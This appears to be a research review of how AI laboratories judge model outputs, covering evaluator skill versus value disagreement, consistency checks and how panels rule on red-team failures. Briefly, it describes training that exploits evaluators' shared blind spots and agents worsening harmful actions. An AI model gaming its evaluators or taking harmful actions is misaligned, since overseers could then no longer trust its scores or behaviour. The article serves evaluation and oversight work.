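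With better evaluators, training rewards fewer wrong answers. If specialists accept 10% of wrong answers where others accept 30%, many misleading answers stop earning high scores. But training then favors the kinds of misleading answers that specialists still accept. This resembles Irving and Askell's worry that debate would amplify a judge's weaknesses, and it means that an evaluator's accuracy on last month's answers can overstate her accuracy on the answers that training produces next.

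Slowing the flow of claims may help more. Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to replies of about 55 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, instead of almost instant replies of nearly 300 words. The model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. A laboratory could have evaluators check a long answer one claim at a time. The experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy, so the method still needs testing on evaluators.

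AI can also do some of the checking. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, and in those on COVID-19 claims, people became more accurate after reading two AI systems argue. But the claims were fixed, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit would survive if a lab trained a model to win the approval of people who had this help. An AI that helps evaluators might also favor long, neat answers, as they do, if it was trained on their preferences.

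An assistant helps evaluators more safely by giving them results they can check than by giving them its opinion. For example, it can run the code, or find the sentence in a source that supports or contradicts a claim. Liu, Shi and Sun note that when a program can check the whole answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, laboratories can reward correct answers directly, without evaluators. They still need evaluators for tone, style and much of safety, where no such check exists.

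A laboratory can find out whether training is exploiting its evaluators' mistakes. After each round, it can pay experts to thoroughly check some of the answers that the reward model scores highest, then use those answers as gold items to test the evaluators. If the evaluators accept a larger share of the wrong answers than in the previous round, the model is probably exploiting a weakness that they share. Reweighting the same people won't fix that, so the laboratory needs different evaluators or better checks for those answers.

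## When is disagreement about values and not about skill?

Giving better evaluators more influence makes sense when some answers are better than others. On questions of taste and values, an evaluator can look unskilled simply because she disagrees with her colleagues.

Suppose ten careful evaluators decide which of 100 comic sketches written by a model are offensive. Twenty of the sketches use a character's stammer for laughs. Two of the evaluators stammer, and they call all 20 offensive. The other eight call none of the 20 offensive, and all ten agree about the remaining 80.

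On average, the eight evaluators who don't stammer agree with a colleague 96% of the time, and the two who stammer do so 82% of the time. Any method that estimates skill from agreement will therefore rank those two last. Dawid-Skene would estimate their accuracy at 80% and everyone else's at 100%. A laboratory that weighted evaluators by these estimates would give the least weight to the two people being mocked.

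*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this problem with 150 evaluators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items. Each item had two possible answers and received five responses. The two groups held opposite views on some items. As the share of these items rose, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three similar methods still recovered the majority's views but fewer and fewer of the minority's.

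One method estimates a separate right answer for each group, so an evaluator is marked down only when she disagrees with her own group. In a simulation, its skill estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with how careful the evaluators were, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one right answer for everyone. But careful members of a simulated group always agreed with one another. On real ratings, the method improved predictions of what people find polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they find offensive.

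### Asking the same question twice

A laboratory can learn more by repeating some questions a week or two later. An evaluator who changes her answer is noisy, at least on that question, while one who repeats an answer that most colleagues reject probably holds a different view. For example, the two evaluators who stammer would presumably object to the same 20 sketches again.

Researchers rarely check whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. When Harvey and colleagues asked about it in interviews, one researcher replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often people agreed with themselves.

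Sixteen online workers labeled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. Earlier evaluators had disagreed on these texts. The workers repeated their own answer 74% of the time and agreed with one another 67% of the time, so much of the apparent disagreement between them came from individuals answering inconsistently.

For questions with two possible answers, we can estimate how much. If everyone had the same settled views and slipped at random, two people would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself. Any shortfall reflects differences in their settled views:

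share of items on which settled views differ = ½ × (1 − (2 × agreement with others − 1) ÷ (2 × agreement with oneself − 1))

| Question | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Settled views differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | about 13% |
| Does this phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | about 7% |

Pairs of people gave different answers about offensiveness 32% of the time, but by this estimate they held different settled views on only about 13% of the texts. The estimate is rough, because 16 people is a small sample and a real change of mind counts as noise.

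Identifying which texts divide people's settled views is harder. Abercrombie and colleagues expected a text to be subjective if people disagreed about it but each answered consistently, and ambiguous or difficult if they also answered inconsistently. To check, two researchers labelled texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the measured agreement, but this was a weak test because the two researchers hardly agreed with each other on some tasks.

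Evaluators can also be consistently wrong. Ruth and Omar, for example, would prefer the long, neat answer every week. A laboratory can tell a mistake from a difference in values by supplying the missing fact and asking again. If Ruth learns that the longer answer names the wrong drug, she should change her choice. The evaluators who stammer may well still object to the sketch after learning that its author meant no harm.

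### Answers with no preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the answers used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) express no preference. They sort answers into four classes, with examples from people who rated the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Class | Example | Suggested treatment |
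|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the person is confused or the task is faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the evaluators |
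| Genuine preference, sometimes not yet firm | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training and preserve real differences |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A laboratory can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two responses, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value. They take an answer that changes when the question is repeated as a sign of a non-attitude, and an answer that changes when the question is reworded as a sign of a constructed preference.

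Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM, a 2024 dataset of ratings that people gave while talking to chatbots. In 44 cases, the same person rated identical replies to identical messages at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classifications also depend on the researchers' judgment, and identical greetings may have come at different points in a conversation.

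It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports it in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items, but an appendix using the same similarity cutoff reports it in 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

The second check used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

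### How many harm labels changed?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent evaluators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. Their appendix supports a lower figure. They split the evaluators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew panels of five from each, and compared the verdicts with those of panels drawn from all evaluators. Verdicts differed on 17 requests for the more consistent half and 11 for the less consistent half.

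Filtering out the less consistent evaluators changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. The published figure of 18.7%, or 28 of 150, seems to add the two results. Dropping half the evaluators at random would probably also have changed some verdicts, because the dataset was designed to include many borderline requests.

The paper also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

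A bigger problem is that this filter measures how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeats of the same request. It compares that variation with the variation in random sets of requests she rated, so someone who sees a real difference between two privacy requests can count as inconsistent. The less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful, so filtering them out made the labels stricter. This may have removed noise, but it may also have removed people with a more permissive view, which would be the same mistake as discounting the two evaluators who stammer.

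To measure consistency, a laboratory should use real repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If 20 repeated items have two possible answers each and passing requires 17 matches, a guesser would pass less than once in 700 tries, and someone who gives the same answer 95% of the time would pass 98% of the time. But someone who gives the same answer only 74% of the time would still pass about one time in five.

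### Is it the item, the person or the wording?

If some items were ambiguous, people would disagree about them no matter how they were asked to judge them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses in each pair. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

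The students disagreed strongly on about 10% of items in the first format and 13% in the second, but the items were mostly different. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends largely on the task's wording and on whether the judges are people or language models. Their results don't show whether different groups of people disagree.

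A student's ratings implied the same preference as her direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students made the same direct choice (59%). The change in format may explain some of the mismatch, but the students never repeated a judgment in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of it. With only two judges per item, one careless answer can also make a clear item look ambiguous.

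A laboratory should rule out a vague instruction as the cause of a disagreement before treating it as a clash of values. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Both will pass any consistency check, and a clearer definition may lead them to agree. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who instead treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay many of the evaluators.

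### What recorded demographics show

To find out whether groups judge safety differently, researchers need many answers per item from people whose backgrounds they know. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans, recruited for balance by age and race, to judge the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The same-label rule could also remove someone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe.

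Agreement within each racial group depended on the measure. By one measure, Latino evaluators agreed with one another the most. By two others, white evaluators agreed the most and multiracial evaluators the least.

The newer PluriHarms data suggest that demographics predict harm ratings only weakly. Li and colleagues found that people's demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to interact, while features of the request explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, although race and sexual orientation slightly changed how strongly people reacted to harm to children.

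A small average effect can hide a large one on a particular subject. In the sketch example, having a stammer makes no difference to 80 verdicts but decides the other 20. Ivey and colleagues cite earlier research in which conservatives were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic. But because the average effects are small, a laboratory can't hire one person from each group and assume that person represents the group.

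Asking about relevant experience may work better than a full demographic survey. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that questions about people's experiences online help predict their ratings and collect less personal information. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, education and politics were almost useless for predicting whose ratings were inconsistent.

### Whose answers should count?

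One argument for weighting evaluators by competence is that many judgments about harm depend on facts. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor can't judge how dangerous a request about it is, so her rating doesn't represent anybody's values. If every rating counts equally, guesses and misreadings affect how the model treats its users, without making anyone better represented. Weighting by competence also needn't favour the majority, as long as the laboratory tests evaluators on checkable facts rather than measuring how often they agree with each other.

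The case for representing the affected population equally is that no facts settle disagreements about values. If nobody can show that one person's view of a joke is more accurate than another's, there are no grounds for giving that person more votes. On this view, the people who live with a model's behaviour have a better claim to decide than those who happen to pass a test. A reasoning test that favours more educated people could also make the labels more lenient without anyone intending it, since more educated people gave lower harm ratings.

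However, equal votes don't protect a minority. If 20% of a population objects to something, a random panel of five will include no objectors 33% of the time, and objectors will be a majority only 6% of the time. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, five answers per item were enough to recover a group's views with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of evaluators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. To learn what a small group thinks, a laboratory has to make that group a larger share of its evaluators than it is of the population.

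Others would keep the whole distribution of answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should not discard variation in labels, because it is rich information. A single label hides the difference between a 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict. With the full distribution, a company can use the same data to build a cautious model for schools and a freer one for comedy writers. A later team can also revisit a decision that the first team got wrong. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes a growing body of work that takes this approach instead of inferring one true answer.

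The distribution of answers includes noise as well as people's views. On politeness, models trained on Ivey and colleagues' cleaned-up labels were better than models trained on the raw answers. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that estimates each person's stable opinion, then scores a model against those opinions. Keeping the distribution is also expensive. DICES collected more than 100 answers per conversation, while most projects collect only three to five. And a model still has to answer a request or refuse it, so someone has to turn the distribution into a decision.

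### Splitting the question

A laboratory could combine these approaches by splitting each question into a factual part, where it weights evaluators' answers by skill, and a value part, which it puts to a representative sample.

Take the supposed locksmith's apprentice who asks how to open a neighbour's front door. The laboratory first asks locksmiths whether the model's instructions would work, and weights their answers by their records on gold items. Suppose this gives a 90% chance that they would. It then asks 100 members of the public whether the model should have refused, first assuming that the instructions work and then assuming that they don't. If 70 would want a refusal in the first case and 20 in the second, the expected share who object is:

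0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%

The public doesn't need to know anything about locks to judge what a chatbot should do, and locksmiths get no extra say. The laboratory still has to choose what share of people must object for the answer to count as a failure, and that choice is also a value judgment.

Both parts can matter, as they did when safety researchers disagreed about the proposals in *TASTE*. But the two parts may not add up to the judgment that people would make about the whole. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often gave different answers when the format changed. Li and colleagues came close to such a split by having AI models describe each request by its harmful actions, likely effects and the values at stake, but most of the variation in ratings remained unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation was noise, but some may have been judgment that the descriptions missed.

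Some questions can't be split this way. Suppose the laboratory asks whether one of the sketches demeans people who stammer. It can measure some relevant facts, such as how many people who stammer feel hurt by the sketch. But those facts don't settle the question, because a sketch can hurt people without demeaning them, or demean people who laugh along.

People who stammer have heard others imitate them both fondly and cruelly, so they may notice a cruel detail that their colleagues miss. Noticing it is a kind of skill, but the same experience also affects how much the cruelty matters to them, which is a value. The laboratory can't write gold items to separate the two, because whoever writes the answer key must first decide which sketches are demeaning.

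If the laboratory treats this as a question of skill, the two evaluators who stammer should probably decide it. If it treats this as a question of values and samples the whole population, other people will nearly always outvote them. The laboratory can report the two groups' verdicts separately, but it still has to decide whether its model should write such sketches.

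## How should a panel decide red-team verdicts?

Whatever values a laboratory chooses, its evaluators need a written rule to judge whether a model broke it. In a preference comparison, an evaluator only has to choose the better of two answers, but a red-team verdict depends on what the laboratory counts as a failure. Real failures are also rare, some are much more serious than others, and missing one can do far more harm than a false alarm.

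### What counts as a failure?

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on whatever an automated grader detected.

Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models to eight automated graders. One of the researchers labelled every response under a written rule and found 48 failures, or 4.6%. The failure rate reported by the graders ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. The eight graders agreed on 928 responses, but 39 of the 48 failures were among the 112 they disagreed about.

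The choice of grader changed which model looked safer. By the researcher's labels, Llama 2 failed 4.2% of the time and Llama 3 failed 5.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. With a grader called HarmBench, the rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With OpenAI's moderation tool, they were 3.5% and 7.7%. HarmBench missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool, which is given the response without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

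The failure rate also depended on the cutoff. One grader rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting every rating of 3 or more as a failure gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. At the lower cutoff, the grader counted 48 failures, the same number as the researcher, but missed 16 of the researcher's failures and wrongly flagged 16 other responses.

Some of these disagreements were mistakes, but others came from different views on whether a model fails whenever it does what a harmful request asks or only when its answer could cause harm. Suppose a model agrees to write fake news and produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. It has complied, but nobody is likely to be fooled. The researcher's rule combined both views. It counted steps towards a weapons or hacking goal as a failure even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausibly harmful. These labels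 came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

Other projects use different criteria. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), evaluators counted compliance with a harmful request as a failure even if the instructions were wrong. In *SciHazard* (2026), experts checked the facts, looked for missing steps, and rated separately whether someone could carry out the instructions and how much new risk they added. A useless recipe for a poison would count as a failure under the first rule and get a low severity grade under the second. A laboratory can use the first rule to test whether its model refuses reliably and the second to assess how dangerous the model is.

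A severity grade is especially useful where answers on the same subject can be safe or dangerous. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5*, its safety document for that model, that a yes-or-no line between answering and refusing works badly in biology and cybersecurity. A general answer may be safe, while a sufficiently detailed one helps an attacker.

### How often do evaluators agree?

Anthropic's evaluators often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

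Agreement was higher in some recent studies. In *RedVox* (2026), pairs of native speakers judged the safety of responses in five languages. Their agreement was 0.65 when "controversial" was a separate category and 0.78 when the researchers merged it with "unsafe". In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people judged the actions of AI agents that operate phones, and their agreement was probably between 0.69 and 0.85.

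But these statistics don't show that evaluators have improved, because agreement depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose two evaluators each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, and make their mistakes independently. Their agreement by Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is 0.72 if half the transcripts contain a failure but 0.23 if only 2% do, even though their error rates are the same. *RedVox* uses a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which would give 0.89 in the 2% case.

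This may also explain part of a puzzling result in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025). Seventeen people rated the harmfulness of responses from four models, and their agreement was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Because the same people rated both models, their skill can't explain the gap unless Claude's responses were harder to judge. If a model rarely produces harmful responses, small disagreements make up most of the variation in its ratings.

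Clearer instructions can raise agreement. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes AI graders that rated the severity of omissions from clinical notes. Two models without written definitions of severity reached a kappa of only 0.18, while two others given definitions, worked examples and a four-step procedure reached 0.66. The two pairs also used different models and graded different sets of omissions, so the instructions may not explain the whole increase. The second pair also gave more severe grades, and their agreement doesn't prove that those grades were right.

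### One thousand transcripts and 20 failures

When failures are rare, most flags are false, even those from very good evaluators. Failure rates vary widely between tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports violations on 0% to 2% of harmful requests in chat, but 30% on a test of the model as an agent.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure, and an evaluator has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. She flags 20 × 0.9 = 18 real failures and 980 × 0.05 = 49 harmless transcripts, so only 27% of her flags are right. If 300 of the transcripts contained a failure, she would flag 270 of them and 35 harmless ones, and 89% of her flags would be right.

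A second, equally good evaluator helps in different ways depending on how the laboratory combines the two verdicts. If both must flag a transcript, the hit rate is 0.9², or 81%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05², or 0.25%. If one flag is enough, the hit rate is 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

| Rule | Real failures flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
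|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both of two evaluators | 16 | 2 | 87% |
| Either of two evaluators | 20 | 96 | 17% |
| Majority of three evaluators | 19 | 7 | 73% |

The majority rule needs about 2,100 readings rather than 3,000, because the third evaluator reads a transcript only when the first two disagree. All these figures assume that evaluators' errors are independent, and correlated errors would make the second opinion less useful.

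Many laboratories could raise the share of real failures among the transcripts a panel reads by having an automated grader screen them first. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people checked 6,642 responses that such a grader had flagged and judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. At that rate, 84% of our evaluator's flags would be right. However, the panel doesn't see the failures that the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader of AI agents that caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns.

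A laboratory should therefore also send evaluators a large random sample of the transcripts that the grader cleared. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 missed failures among 10,000 cleared transcripts.

### When is a transcript worth flagging?

The best rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a failure, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that a transcript contains a failure. Clearing the transcript has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is cheaper when

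*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a failure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

In the example, the two evaluators' verdicts give these probabilities:

| Verdicts | Real failures | Harmless transcripts | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
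| Only one flags it | 3.6 | 93.1 | 3.7% |
| Neither flags it | 0.2 | 884.5 | 0.02% |

Which rule is better depends on the transcripts with one flag. Flagging them all catches 3.6 more failures but adds 93.1 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

When a laboratory is screening for problems to investigate, a flag from either of two evaluators should often be enough, because a false alarm may take ten minutes of a specialist's time, while a missed failure may reach millions of users. In a published count, wrongly including a transcript may be about as bad as wrongly leaving one out, so both evaluators should have to agree. A laboratory can apply both rules to the same verdicts, giving its engineers the longer list and publishing the shorter one.

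The threshold should also depend on severity. If missing real help with a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. If missing a rude remark is only five times as bad, the threshold is 17%, and a single flag isn't enough. The laboratory should set these ratios itself and ask evaluators only how likely a failure is. Otherwise, a worried evaluator may flag everything about biology, and the laboratory will count severity twice, once in the flag and once in the threshold.

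### Correcting a published rate

A published failure rate mixes real failures with false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula:

expected reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With one evaluator in the example, the reported failure rate is 6.7%, although the true rate is 2%. If the laboratory then improves the model and real failures fall from 20 to 10, reported failures fall only from 67 to about 59, because nearly all the false alarms remain. If two evaluators must agree, reported failures fall from about 19 to 11, which is much closer to the real 50% reduction.

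False alarms can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. These numbers imply that the judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first model, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A laboratory that compares models therefore has to measure the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate on each one.

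If the two rates are known, the formula can be turned around, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For one evaluator, this gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the laboratory had measured that rate as 4%, the result would be 3.1%, and at 6% it would be 0.8%. Even with 475 harmless gold items, an error of one percentage point would be typical.

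The correction works much better when two evaluators must agree. As long as their mistakes are independent, the same errors in each person's measured false-alarm rate would give corrected estimates between about 1.9% and 2.1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the hit rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two conditions using 48 checked items per condition. The true difference could have been from about −15 to +20 percentage points.

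### Strict and lenient evaluators

The laboratory needs each evaluator's hit rate and false-alarm rate, because someone who misses every failure can still have a high accuracy score. It has to measure both rates on gold items that include many real failures, because 100 random transcripts would contain only about two.

The table compares a strict evaluator, who flags anything doubtful, with a lenient one, who flags only blatant failures. The last two columns show how likely a transcript is to contain a failure given each evaluator's verdict, assuming 2% of all transcripts contain one.

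| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | After she flags it | After she clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 9% | 0.05% |
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 59% | 0.6% |

The strict evaluator is only 80% accurate overall and the lenient one 98%, but the strict one is far better at screening because a transcript she clears is almost certainly harmless. The lenient evaluator's flags are better evidence for a published count.

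To combine their verdicts, the laboratory starts with the odds of a failure, here 20 to 980, and multiplies them by *hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate* for each flag and by *(1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)* for each clearance. If the strict evaluator flags a transcript and the lenient one clears it, the chance of a failure is about 3%, which is high enough to investigate the transcript but far too low to publish it as a failure.

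People can also use a severity scale differently even when they largely agree. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts scored harm from 0 to 100 with an agreement of 0.85, but their average scores were 46, 44 and 36. With a fixed cutoff of 40, the third expert would often have cleared transcripts that the other two failed. A laboratory can correct for these differences by comparing each person's scores on the same gold items.

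### Which verdicts need a specialist?

An evaluator can't judge how dangerous an answer is if she can't tell whether it is right. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they didn't know whether their crowd workers had the expertise to judge instructions for making bombs or drugs. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with easier material. An annotator who can program may see that code won't run, but accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

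Specialists don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to people with mental health problems, after a 90-minute joint practice session. Their agreement on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD.

Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 because she wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the model to suggest professional help without claiming to be a therapist. More training in psychiatry wouldn't settle this, because the laboratory has to decide whether its policy requires the explicit statement. The psychiatrists could then agree on whether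 a response contains it. Agreement may also look low partly because the responses were similar, since ratings typically differed from the group's average by only about half a point.

A laboratory that uses a single specialist can't detect such differences. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices, each with help from one of two AI models, planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One subject-matter expert scored all the plans with an outside organisation's rubric. For *SciHazard*, by contrast, three experts with matching backgrounds scored every item independently. This triples the scoring work, but it reveals when a grade depends on who gave it.

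### A second stage for disputes

Paying specialists to read every transcript is too expensive, so a laboratory can save them for disputes. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did this for 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Two evaluators judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate verdict. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and nobody saw the same conversation twice.

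This rule misses some disputes. If one person answers "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", they are only one point apart but disagree about whether the model failed. A laboratory that needs a yes-or-no verdict should send those cases to the third person as well. It would also be safer for her to record her view before reading the explanations, so that a persuasive colleague doesn't sway her.

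Suppose the arbitrator in our example is a specialist with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The two ordinary evaluators agree on all but 97 transcripts, and she rules on those.

| Panel | Transcripts the specialist reads | Real failures flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 1,000 | 19 | 20 |
| Two evaluators, specialist settles disputes | 97 | 20 | 4 |

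The panel does better than the specialist alone and uses less than a tenth of her time. Its advantage would be smaller in practice, because disputed transcripts are harder than average and she would make more mistakes on them.

A second stage that reviews only disputed verdicts can't correct mistakes that the whole panel makes. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading AI models graded the severity of agents' actions and agreed very closely (0.91). But all three underrated the severity of every case in which an agent took a harmful step and then made it worse. The specialist should therefore also review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including clearances.

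Disputes can also reveal gaps in the policy. Weidinger and colleagues' evaluators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules, and whether to blame the model when the attacker had pushed it into a bad answer. Once a specialist has settled such a question, the laboratory should add the answer to the written policy and rejudge similar earlier transcripts. Otherwise, the model's measured failure rate may change only because the policy changed.

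### Why the finder shouldn't rule

The person who found a possible failure has usually spent time on it and may earn money or credit if it counts. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, 495 people competed for cash by looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a separate panel judged their 200 reports. In several cases, the panel found that the submitter's argument didn't match the submitter's own data. The panel could check this because the software had recorded every prompt and response, so nobody could show only the attempts that had worked.

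Even an honest attacker knows what she was trying to make the model do, so she may count an answer as a success when it looks harmless to others. When Ganguli and colleagues left the attacker out, agreement on yes-or-no verdicts rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The increase is modest, and it doesn't show whether the attackers or the reviewers were right.

Counting the finder's vote can also undo the benefit of a second opinion. In the example, if the finder claims a failure in all 1,000 transcripts and is one of the two evaluators who must agree, the other evaluator effectively decides alone, and the panel reports 49 false alarms instead of 2.

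The finder should still explain why the answer is dangerous, since she may be the only person who knows. At DEF CON, the panel sent most reports back at the first stage, and submitters could discuss them and return with better evidence. One submitter complained when the panel rejected single examples, then gathered enough evidence of wider failures to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus.
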